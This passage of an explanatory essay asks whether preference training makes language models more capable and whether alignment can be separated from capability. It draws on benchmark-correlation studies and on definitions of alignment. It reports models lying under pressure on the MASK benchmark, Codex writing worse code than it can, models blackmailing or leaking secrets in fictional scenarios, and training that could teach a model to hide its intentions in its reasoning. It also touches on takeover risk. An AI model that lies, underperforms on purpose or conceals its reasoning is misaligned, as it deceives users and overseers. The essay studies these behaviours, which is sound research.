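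Studies of models' internals haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that gained a measurable role in reasoning during training, and takes them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and found that its internal ability to tell sound reasoning from planted mistakes stayed flat. Its first-try accuracy on school maths rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as sharpening of existing ability, since the model could solve nearly every problem at the start, but this also left it little room to show a new ability.

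In late 2026 the original finding still holds in some settings. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), published in October, again found that base models match or pass their conventionally trained versions as the number of attempts approaches 256. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, concludes that the outcome depends on how hard the task is for the base model. Training mostly makes the model more reliable at what it can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. This seems the best reading of the evidence, including Sun and colleagues' experiment with made-up programming puzzles, where partial credit led a model to solutions it had never produced. But most of these models are small, and the much longer training runs at leading laboratories may give different results.

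### From automatic checks to preferences

How much of this applies to preference training depends on who wrote the answers the model trains on. In classic RLHF, the model learns from its own attempts, as it does with verifiable rewards. If training with a perfect checker mostly increases how often the model produces solutions it already knows, training with a less accurate reward model is unlikely to do better on the same problems. The main exception is that a good rater can give partial credit for a failed proof, unlike an all-or-nothing checker.

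DPO on other models' answers, by contrast, can show the model text that it would rarely or never have written. If a stronger model writes the preferred answers, this resembles learning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which did extend what a model could solve. After DPO with preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, Olmo 3's Think model solved more AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. *Olmo 3* describes this as an expansion of the model's "reasoning frontier". Training the model to imitate the same preferred answers had lowered its scores, so the comparison with weaker answers clearly contributed to the gain.

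The results for Tülu 3 are less encouraging. Lambert and colleagues scored coding by whether any of ten attempts succeeded, which makes it one of the few measures of preference training over repeated attempts. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 86.2 to 83.9, while the 405-billion one's rose from 95.7 to 97.2. The stages compared here support the three senses of "smarter" to very different degrees:

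| Training | More often right on the first try | Solves more in many tries | Better at unrelated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3, DPO | Usually, less so in the largest model | Mixed, on coding only | Little evidence |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | Yes, in maths and coding | Yes, up to 32 tries | Little evidence |
| Delta learning on weak pairs | Yes, on most tests | Not compared | Little evidence |
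| Verifiable rewards | Yes | Disputed, depends on difficulty | Little evidence |

The last column matters most to the claim that preference training makes models *generally* smarter, but these experiments were not designed to test it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used preference data covering mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following, then tested the models on much the same subjects. Higher scores in several subjects may therefore reflect either an improvement in a general ability or training in each subject.

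The limited evidence suggests that gains from preference training don't spread in any simple way. When the developers of Olmo 3 increased the share of coding prompts in the preference data, coding scores went down. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested a skill further from the model's training by measuring whether Olmo 3 gives more weight to a source with a coherent account of its methods than to one whose account makes no sense. On the paper's scale, where 0 means that the model makes no distinction, the score fell from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.39 after preference training with DPO. It then rose to 0.61 after training with verifiable rewards, a stage that mostly rewards correct answers. This result covers only one narrow skill in one family of models.

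## Do benchmark correlations show that alignment and capability are the same thing?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across dozens of models from 2023 and 2024. Two popular benchmarks of human preference correlated fairly closely with capability, but this correlation is weak evidence that alignment and capability are the same thing.

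### How the method works

Ren and colleagues began with two tables of scores, one for 26 chat models and one for 27 base models. Each had a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, medicine, mathematics, logic and common sense. The researchers rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with a wide spread of scores would not dominate.

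They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table. It gives each benchmark a weight w and adds up the model's rescaled scores z:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, whose squares must sum to 1, spread the models out as much as possible. This weighted sum, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number per model captures most of the differences between models. Among chat models, the sum ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

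Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place apart, so the squared gaps add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones come out near zero. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that the more capable models did worse.

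| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Chat models | Base models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that visitors vote for | 62.1% | – |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| IFEval | Obeying checkable instructions | 57.8% | 16.6% |
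| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88.6% | −90.6% |

About half of all the safety benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely.

### How strong is a strong correlation?

Ren and colleagues give two correlations for comparison. Students' scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average in chat models. MT-Bench's correlation with capability is above 67.5%, while Chatbot Arena's is below it. Ren and colleagues count any correlation under 40% as low.

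The 67.5% yardstick is too low because it compares one benchmark with another, while the safety figures compare a benchmark with a score that combines twelve. Combining tests averages out the peculiarities of each, so correlations with the combined score tend to be higher. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capability score at 83% on average, partly because each contributes to it. By that standard, MT-Bench looks much like a typical capability benchmark, while Chatbot Arena looks like an atypical one. But MATH, a set of competition problems, has the lowest correlation of the twelve, at 61.5%, and mathematics is clearly a capability. A figure like Arena's could therefore mean that a benchmark measures a somewhat separate skill, or a mixture of skill and conduct.

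The figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval around 62.1% runs from 31% to 81%. The real uncertainty is larger, since eight of the chat models were different sizes of the same Qwen model and some of the 26 had no Arena rating. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compares tests of how safely AI agents behave. The correlation between two of the tests was −64% with seven models but 2% with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

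The negative correlations are a further reason not to equate correlation with sameness. Sycophancy scores correlate with capability slightly more strongly than Arena scores do, but negatively, so more capable models tend to score worse. If a strong correlation meant that two things were the same, resisting sycophancy would be a form of incompetence. That kind of conclusion would be right for WMDP, because it is a knowledge test with the score inverted. Both correlations are strong, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at what each benchmark asks.

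### From correlation to cause

A correlation between benchmarks across finished models would look the same whether or not preference training makes models smarter. Suppose preference training raises every model's MT-Bench score by the same amount and leaves its knowledge and reasoning unchanged. The order of the models, and therefore the correlation, would stay the same. Both would also stay the same if training made every model equally smarter.

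The base models had not gone through the preference training that produces a chat model, yet their MT-Bench scores correlated with capability at 64.2%, and some of the best base models scored higher than many chat models. Preference training can hardly explain these results. More likely, a model that knows more and reasons better writes answers that the judge prefers. This supports Hendrycks's premise that people prefer smarter models, at least where an AI judge is a fair substitute for people. But the argument also requires preference training to make models more capable.

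The amount of computing used to train a model correlated with its MT-Bench score at 79.8% and its Arena score at 61.5%, almost exactly as the capability score did. Ren and colleagues took this amount from published estimates or multiplied the model's size by the amount of text it learned from, so it does not depend on human preferences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes that researchers treat model size as an upstream cause of the abilities behind benchmark scores, though its own statistical model does not allow causal inference. If size drives both capability and preference scores, the two will rise together across models whatever effect preference training has.

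The published capability scores also can't be used to compare a base model with its chat version. The researchers calculated the scores for base models and chat models separately, so each score only shows how a model compares with others in the same group. Qwen 1.5 72B scores 2.14 as a base model and 0.76 as a chat model, but that difference doesn't show that it lost capability.

### The choice of models

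Readers of the researchers' forum summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, raised two more problems. First, shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and that newer models have probably had more safety work, so a benchmark might track capability only because developers improved safety and capability over the same years. Second, someone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could choose a sample of models that gives that result.

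Adam Khoja, a co-author, largely accepted this. Khoja replied that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks are used, and that the researchers do not claim the correlations will persist in more capable models or under new safety techniques. Khoja thinks the method makes most sense among models trained in the same way, or even within a single family. The main results, however, pool chat models from about nine families.

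Release dates affect correlations between capability benchmarks too. The research organisation Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that sparse data spanning many years produces higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The IFEval results suggest that the correlation depends heavily on how a model was trained. IFEval tests whether models follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Scores correlated only weakly with capability in base models, but much more strongly in chat models. This is probably because even a capable base model often doesn't try to follow instructions. Once a model has been trained to follow them, its success depends more on its ability.

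Khoja hopes that developers will design future training to have this effect. Ideally, training would "entangle" every safety property with capability, so that more capable models would also be safer. A high correlation would then be a sign that developers had found a method that keeps working as models grow. That might be a good reason for safety researchers to move on to other problems, but it wouldn't show that the safety property was the same thing as capability.

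The other problem is that correlation doesn't measure how much scores differ between models. If ten models scored between 90.1 and 90.9 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. Yet making a model more capable would add less than a point, while a targeted safety method might add several. In a diagram, *Safetywashing* describes a benchmark as open to misuse if it has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, but the paper hardly mentions slope again. A commenter called nostalgebraist asked what slope meant and suggested reporting how much scores vary between models. Khoja agreed that variance was the more natural way to put it.

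### Capability renamed, or the wrong test?

Even if the figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are exactly right, they can support two conclusions. One is that alignment is capability under another name. Treating them as distinct would then be what Ren and colleagues call a jangle fallacy, the mistake of believing two things differ because their names do. The other is that these two benchmarks do not measure alignment, or at least not the parts of it that matter for safety. Ren and colleagues lean towards the first but allow for the second, writing that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

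*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity, used Arena ratings as a measure of capability. It compared them with its own results to find out whether more capable models were safer, and the correlation was only about 10%. Another study classed Arena as an alignment benchmark, but its use here as a measure of capability suggests that this label is wrong.

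If alignment were only capability, any good test of alignment would track capability. An appendix to *Safetywashing* reports results on RuLES, which gives a model rules and checks whether it follows them. The correlation with capability was 41.6% on simple cases, 23.5% when users sent unrelated messages, and 16.1% when users tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. *Safetywashing* classes RuLES as a test of strict instruction-following rather than alignment. But if alignment means following operators' goals, as the paper says, then following an operator's rules under pressure tests it at least as well as winning a vote for the better answer.

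A benchmark can also track capability closely and still measure something else. Suppose a preference score is the sum of two unrelated qualities, competence and conduct. If competence varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and conduct with one of 5, the score's ordinary (Pearson) correlation with competence is

10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89

If the models are similar in ability, so that their competence varies by only 2 points, the correlation falls to 2/√(2² + 5²), or 0.37, even though the test is the same and conduct matters as much as before. The chat models in *Safetywashing* had between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, so large differences in competence could easily have hidden smaller differences in conduct.

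### Splitting a score in two

Ren and colleagues give a clear example of such a mixture in their work on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in an answer and a(c) is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

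Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)·(1 − a(c))]

The first part is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the model is highly accurate. Suppose one model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Another model is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. It is overconfident, but its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is much better.

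Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with MMLU accuracy at 95.5%, but performance on the square root of its calibration component correlated at only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the corresponding correlations with accuracy were 98.5% and 15.2%. The separation isn't perfect, since the calibration component still correlated with accuracy at 47.9% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. But these results show that the Brier score can closely track accuracy even though calibration and accuracy are different things. By measuring calibration separately, the researchers also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, a drawback of post-training that a gain in accuracy could hide.

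The Brier score works well enough for comparing two methods on one model, where accuracy may barely change. Developers could use preference benchmarks the same way, to compare versions of a single model. Ren and colleagues don't trust researchers to keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because it is so easy to get a better score by using a more capable model. They would rather remove the capability part from the benchmark itself.

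Several of them, including Hendrycks, later did this for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as a match between a model's beliefs and the truth, and honesty as a match between its statements and its beliefs. A model can therefore be honest while holding false beliefs, or lie despite being well informed. A "belief" here is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Each of the 1,500 examples is about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers asked the question neutrally several times to establish the belief. In a separate prompt, they gave the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for text that would serve somebody's interests. Another language model then extracted the claim from each reply, and a program compared the claims.

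Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A benchmark that only compared a model's statements with the truth would not have separated accuracy from honesty. Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ten models whose rates the paper lists, lied on 27%.

Part of the negative correlation may come from MASK's scoring, which counts a model as not lying when it evades the question or has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model and a large model each lie on half of the questions where they have a belief. If the small one has beliefs on 40% of the questions and the large one on 90%, their honesty scores are 80% and 55%, although they are equally inclined to lie. So knowledge still affects the honesty score, but in this case more knowledge lowers the score. Even so, the MASK results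 are hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty is just another name for capability, because the scores did not rise with scale.

### Analyses of newer models

The general capability factor also appears in later work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 73% between pairs of benchmarks, and 68% when the two come from different categories. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index and finds that it predicts most of the individual scores well.

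In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the broadest new study of safety benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. As in 2024, scores on tests of ethics rose with capability, and so did scores on many tests of bias. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated strongly but negatively with capability. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. None of the study's seven safety categories covers human preference, so it doesn't repeat the result for MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena.

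Desai and colleagues also found that reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. The logic of "distinctions without a difference" would make reasoning and knowledge the same thing. A simpler explanation is that training larger models on more text improves both.

Benchmark correlations also depend on how answers are scored. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, sharing this format predicted agreement between two benchmarks much better than sharing a subject did. *Safetywashing* reports that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 81.2%. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if GPT-4o judged only whether they were truthful and 72.9% if they also had to be informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative,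 so the extra requirement made the score depend more on competence.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in R-Judge, where models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. The correlation with MMLU was 71% when the score measured how well models recognised both safe and unsafe records, but 16% when it measured only how well they recognised safe ones.

They also compared models from the same developer, as Khoja recommends. Their capability score combined MMLU with GPQA, and one of their safety measures was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, this measure's correlation with capability was −44%. Across a larger set of 40 models, it was −16%, though the data were too noisy to establish that the relationship had weakened. Within developers, the correlation was positive for some and negative for others,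 averaging −14%. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks averaged 26% within developers. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar, as one would expect if training choices affect conduct separately from capability.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise finds no general relationship between a model's size and its resistance to attacks. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the Llama and Qwen families. Pooling such families into one correlation can hide these opposite trends.

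These results count against treating alignment as capability under another name, but they don't show that alignment is a single quantity either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the *Safetywashing* data, comparing nine of the benchmarks that do not simply track capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of them barely correlated with one another. Desai and colleagues found that even tests meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal, often gave conflicting results. Alignment may consist of several unrelated tendencies, so that a model can be honest and still easy to jailbreak, or many of the tests may be poor. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious technical and conceptual shortcomings, so poor tests are probably at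 least part of the explanation.

### The charge of safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. A developer can be guilty of it even if safety and capability are different things, because the charge is that the developer's benchmark score doesn't show an improvement in safety. For example, one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

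In another version of BBQ, the text does settle the answer. Its creators included this version as a comparison, and scores on it correlate with capability at 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. The problem has continued in models released since 2024. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other tests of bias, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore train a larger model, publish a higher BBQ score and appear to have reduced bias without trying to.

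Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why this happens, though they don't measure how common each is. People tend to accept work as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. And researchers who apply for safety grants have an incentive to describe ordinary capability work in terms of safety.

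The charge applies to preference scores when a developer gets a higher Arena rating from a larger model and calls the result better alignment. It doesn't apply in the same way if the developer trains an existing model to flatter less and shows that it does. Ren and colleagues ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to publish each benchmark's correlation with capability, so that readers can see how much improvement to expect from a bigger model alone.

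## Can alignment be defined so that competence drops out?

"Alignment as AGI" assumes that aligning an AI means getting it to satisfy people's preferences. Several researchers define alignment differently, so that a system can be fully aligned and still be bad at its job. If one of these definitions holds up, making a model smarter is not the same as aligning it. But a definition can't change what happens when developers train a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. A reply based on such a definition may therefore refute the claim that satisfying our preferences would require AGI without refuting the claim about training.

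### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave the best-known definition of this kind in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers now usually call this intent alignment.

Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or know too little about H to see that a side effect is unwelcome. The assistant could even try to build an aligned AI and build an unaligned one by mistake. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned in every case, because he uses the word for motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

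Suppose an AI buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano still calls its behaviour aligned, because it was trying to do what H wants. An aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask H first. It weighs how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it can get that wrong too.

If this is what alignment means, aligning an AI doesn't require building an AGI. People want every disease cured, but an AI that tries to help with this and fails is still aligned. What people want an AI to do is also only a small part of what they want from the world. In a forum thread, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment...*, one contributor gives the example of an employer who wants their parents to be well looked after but doesn't want an employee to do it.

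Christiano's definition doesn't refute the claim about training, however. If raters reward working code and the model gets better at programming, then by that definition it has become more capable, perhaps with no change in its motives. Hendrycks could accept the definition and reply that much of what laboratories call alignment doesn't meet it. He and Mazeika said something close to this about task preferences in 2022.

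Even under Christiano's definition, a system needs some competence to be aligned. He admits that it is hard to talk about the alignment of a system with very little competence, such as an assistant that can't recognise or communicate with the person it is meant to help. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, isn't trying to help anyone. Beyond that minimum, more competence doesn't make a system more aligned.

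### Problems that end up under "competence"

In the discussion of the post, one supporter described it as splitting the problem into motivation and competence. Researchers would work out how to build an AI that tries to do what we want, and separately how to make it capable enough to succeed. The split is appealing because the worst dangers seem to fall under motivation. An AI that sincerely tries to help will make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause human extinction. We also know what it looks like for one person to try to help another, whereas nobody can fully specify what they want.

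A critic objected that the split moves some urgent problems into "competence", where they look less important. A well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or invent entertainment they couldn't resist. It might sincerely offer them a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument. It might also fail to protect them from manipulation by other AIs.

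The supporter replied that a well-motivated AI would probably see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. But the critic pointed out that deciding which actions are high-impact already requires some idea of what matters. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle research priorities, but still thought the problems were different enough to have separate names.

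This exchange bears on Hendrycks's argument because some dangers may come from a well-meaning AI's poor judgement. To reduce them, researchers would have to make the AI better at something, such as moral reasoning or recognising manipulation. Christiano's definition excludes competence from alignment but not from safety, so adopting it isn't enough for a researcher who wants to avoid all work that makes AI more capable.

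### Aimability

Ren and colleagues include a similar reply, that alignment is about aimability, in their list of arguments for working on alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on the risks of advanced AI, gives a demanding version of this idea in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition...”* (2023). He says that most of the alignment problem lies in pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and much less in choosing the target.

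Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of improvised parts, with no distinct goal that the rest of the system serves. Such a mind's eventual behavior would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts as it reflected on them. Giving it something like a "goal slot" that stayed stable under reflection would require a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to gain just by working out how to build a mind. The "diamond maximizer" problem, to design an AI that single-mindedly pursues making diamonds, was meant to draw attention to this difficulty. People often respond with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, which Soares thinks misses the point.

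Preference training can change a model's behaviour without giving the model a goal that would survive reflection, so on Soares's view it seems to do little for alignment, whether or not it makes models smarter. In a second essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares complains that laboratories dilute the word "alignment" by using it for superficial results, such as a model that doesn't say bad words. Ren and colleagues give a weaker version of the reply, which adds that alignment is just about making models "helpful, harmless, and honest". This version is weaker because a model needs competence to be helpful.

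Ren and colleagues answer that many such distinctions are "distinctions without a difference", based on correlations between two preference benchmarks and general capability. But neither benchmark measures aimability, because the goal in both is always to give the answer people would like best. To measure aimability, researchers would have to keep the model fixed and vary the goal. Suppose a teacher wants a median function with a hidden mistake for students to find. A highly aimable model would write a broken function for the teacher and a working one for the next user. A model that could only write working code might do very well on a preference benchmark, but it would be harder to aim.

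Even if aimability and capability are distinct, research on one may advance the other. Soares concedes in the second essay that most research that helps people aim AIs probably also helps them build more capable ones. Anyone who understood a messy system well enough to aim it would also find its inefficiencies and errors, and Soares guesses that the first big capability gains would come before the first big alignment gains. Soares, a leading defender of the distinction, therefore expects much the same overlap as Hendrycks does, but expects it to come from understanding how models work rather than from people's preference for smart answers.

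### Could the model have done better?

Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) proposes a test that relies on behaviour instead. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Informally, a model that can't do a task is incompetent, while one that could do it but "chooses" not to is misaligned. More exactly, a model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both

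- outputting A, and
- telling the situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

"Capable" covers latent ability. Researchers can show that a model is capable of a task by getting it to do the task with a better prompt, or after fine-tuning on far less data than it saw in pretraining. They can also show that it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability. These are sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

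To try the test, Chen and colleagues used 158 short programming problems and wrote solutions to 30 of them with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. They placed three solved examples before each problem. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

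The results with correct examples showed that Codex could write better code. For the other condition, the researchers assumed that they could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction, but they didn't test this. They also considered whether the buggy examples had disrupted the model so that it couldn't write good code in that situation. They thought this unlikely to explain much, because such mistakes are common in public code and Codex had seen many of them.

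By this test, a model that writes the broken median function is misaligned if it can tell that the user wants working code and a clearer prompt gets it to sort the list. If nothing gets it to write a working version, the test gives no grounds for calling it anything worse than incompetent. The flattering reply about the short story is harder to judge because, although the model is clearly able to give an honest verdict, it's unclear which preference of the user's should count. A writer may prefer praise today but wish the model had been honest once the magazine rejects the story. If today's preference is the one that counts, the flattering model hasn't failed the test. Applying the test therefore requires first deciding which preferences matter.

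Under the test, alignment doesn't depend on how capable a model is, but it still depends on how competently the model uses the capability it has. Chen and colleagues say that a fully aligned model would always write the best code it could. Suppose a model writes working code 60% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time with the best prompt anyone can find. Training that raised the first figure to 85% and left the second unchanged would count as alignment. On a benchmark that used ordinary prompts, it would look like a 25-point gain in capability.

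Preference training seems mostly to draw out ability that models already have. If so, most of the competence it adds is alignment by the Codex test, even if it also counts as progress towards AGI on some measures. The Codex paper predicted that better alignment would make models substantially more useful, and it suggested RLHF as one way to improve alignment.

The test also works poorly for unreliable models. A model that writes a working function in one attempt out of five is able to do it, but its four failures may be due to chance rather than anything like a choice. Sorting every failure into "can't" or "won't" provides no category for such failures, although much of what preference training improves may be this kind of reliability.

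### Better outcomes at the same level of difficulty

One contributor to the forum thread contrasts intent alignment with "outcome alignment", which means that an AI's effects on the world match what is good. Outcome alignment is closer to what people ultimately care about, but the contributor points out that it doesn't separate alignment research from capability research. An AI can bring about better effects just by being more capable.

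The contributor proposes comparing outcomes that are equally hard to achieve. Research leans towards capability if it steers AGI towards outcomes that take more thought to bring about, and towards alignment if it steers AGI towards more desirable outcomes of the same difficulty.

By this standard, getting an AI to prove a theorem that was beyond it is capability research. Getting it to give an honest reply instead of a flattering one is alignment research, since both replies take about the same skill. The code pair is less clear. The working function is hardly more difficult to write than the broken one, so getting a model to write it might count mostly as alignment, even if the model is small and hasn't learned what a median is, which would make it merely incompetent by the Codex test.

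Nobody has a scale for how much thought an outcome takes, so the proposal helps in thinking about research but not in measuring it. Its advantage is that it allows for degrees. A preference dataset that contains both kinds of pair can push a model in both directions, and a researcher can ask how much of the improvement would remain if task difficulty stayed the same.

### Three ideals that share a name

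Jha and colleagues doubt that any single definition can cover everything researchers mean by alignment. They distinguish three ideals, which can conflict.

| Ideal | A system is misaligned if | Does more competence help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | Its output falls short of the most competent output in some respect | Yes, by definition |
| Social judiciousness | Its outputs, where people use it, create or worsen harmful social trends | Sometimes |
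| Takeover avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world | Not by itself, and it may increase the danger |

If alignment means task reliability, "Alignment as AGI" is nearly true by definition, because a more competent answer is a more aligned one, and a system that was reliable at every task people might set it would be an AGI. Jha and colleagues classify the InstructGPT paper's idea of alignment as task reliability, so the argument does describe an influential line of work.

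It is only nearly true, because getting better at one task need not make a model better at others. Jha and colleagues mention that a model can improve at mathematics while making more false statements, and cite OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than GPT-4.5. So even under this definition, whether preference training makes models *generally* smarter is still an empirical question.

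If alignment means social judiciousness, whether it can be separated from competence depends on the case. A facial recognition system that misidentifies darker-skinned people does harm through incompetence, and better training data would help. A recommender system that maximises clicks by making people addicted may be doing what its designers intended, and making it better at that would increase the harm.

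Takeover avoidance concerns highly competent systems that pursue the wrong goals. If alignment means avoiding takeover, it doesn't follow that alignment is AGI research, because a model that writes better code with the same goals is no less likely to seize control and may be more dangerous. Training a model to hallucinate less would please someone worried about misinformation, but Jha and colleagues note that people worried about takeover might object unless other precautions came with it, because the training makes the model more competent. Similarly, training a model to keep anything undesirable out of its visible reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

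Hendrycks's criticism is most convincing when a laboratory improves task reliability and presents this as progress on avoiding takeover. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are aligning and to what standard, and distinguish the ideal they care about from the proxy they study. A paper that reported a gain in "task reliability" would be much harder to mistake for evidence about takeover.

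### What raters' preferences are about

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) questions whether RLHF aligns models with people's preferences. Raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. The paper calls this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind", because it is about whether something is good as an answer of a certain sort. An all-things-considered preference would also take account of law, morality and everything else that matters, so the two can differ. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but still think on reflection that nobody should offer one.

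On this view, a model learns a standard from raters' choices, and that standard is the real target of alignment. The standard should suit the system's role. For a general chatbot, it is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what the user wants, avoids manipulating the user and may refuse to harm others. It also leaves hard choices to the person who has to make them. For example, someone might be deciding whether to leave a democracy where they risk poverty for a country that offers material security but no political freedom, and nobody may be able to rank those options. A good assistant would help them understand the choice without pretending to know the answer.

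This is another reason to reject the claim that alignment's mandate is too broad. A role has limits, and an assistant can fill its role well without satisfying every wish people have.

Defining alignment to exclude competence does less to answer the claim about training, because being a good thing of its kind is often mostly a matter of competence. A good knife cuts well, and a good median function returns the median. Raters who judge how good a response is as an answer will therefore reward competence wherever they can see it. Hendrycks's premise is that people prefer smarter models, and this explains that preference better than a general liking for intelligence does.

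Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect reward models trained on such judgements not to generalise well beyond their original context. Their main concern is that verdicts on single answers don't represent what a person would want across different situations and over a long period. This could be true even though a reward model trained on votes from a mathematics forum was able to judge answers on other subjects. If so, what models learn from raters about correct answers would generalise better than what they learn about values, which would support Hendrycks's complaint that training on task preferences does more for competence than for human values.

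### Treating limits on capability separately

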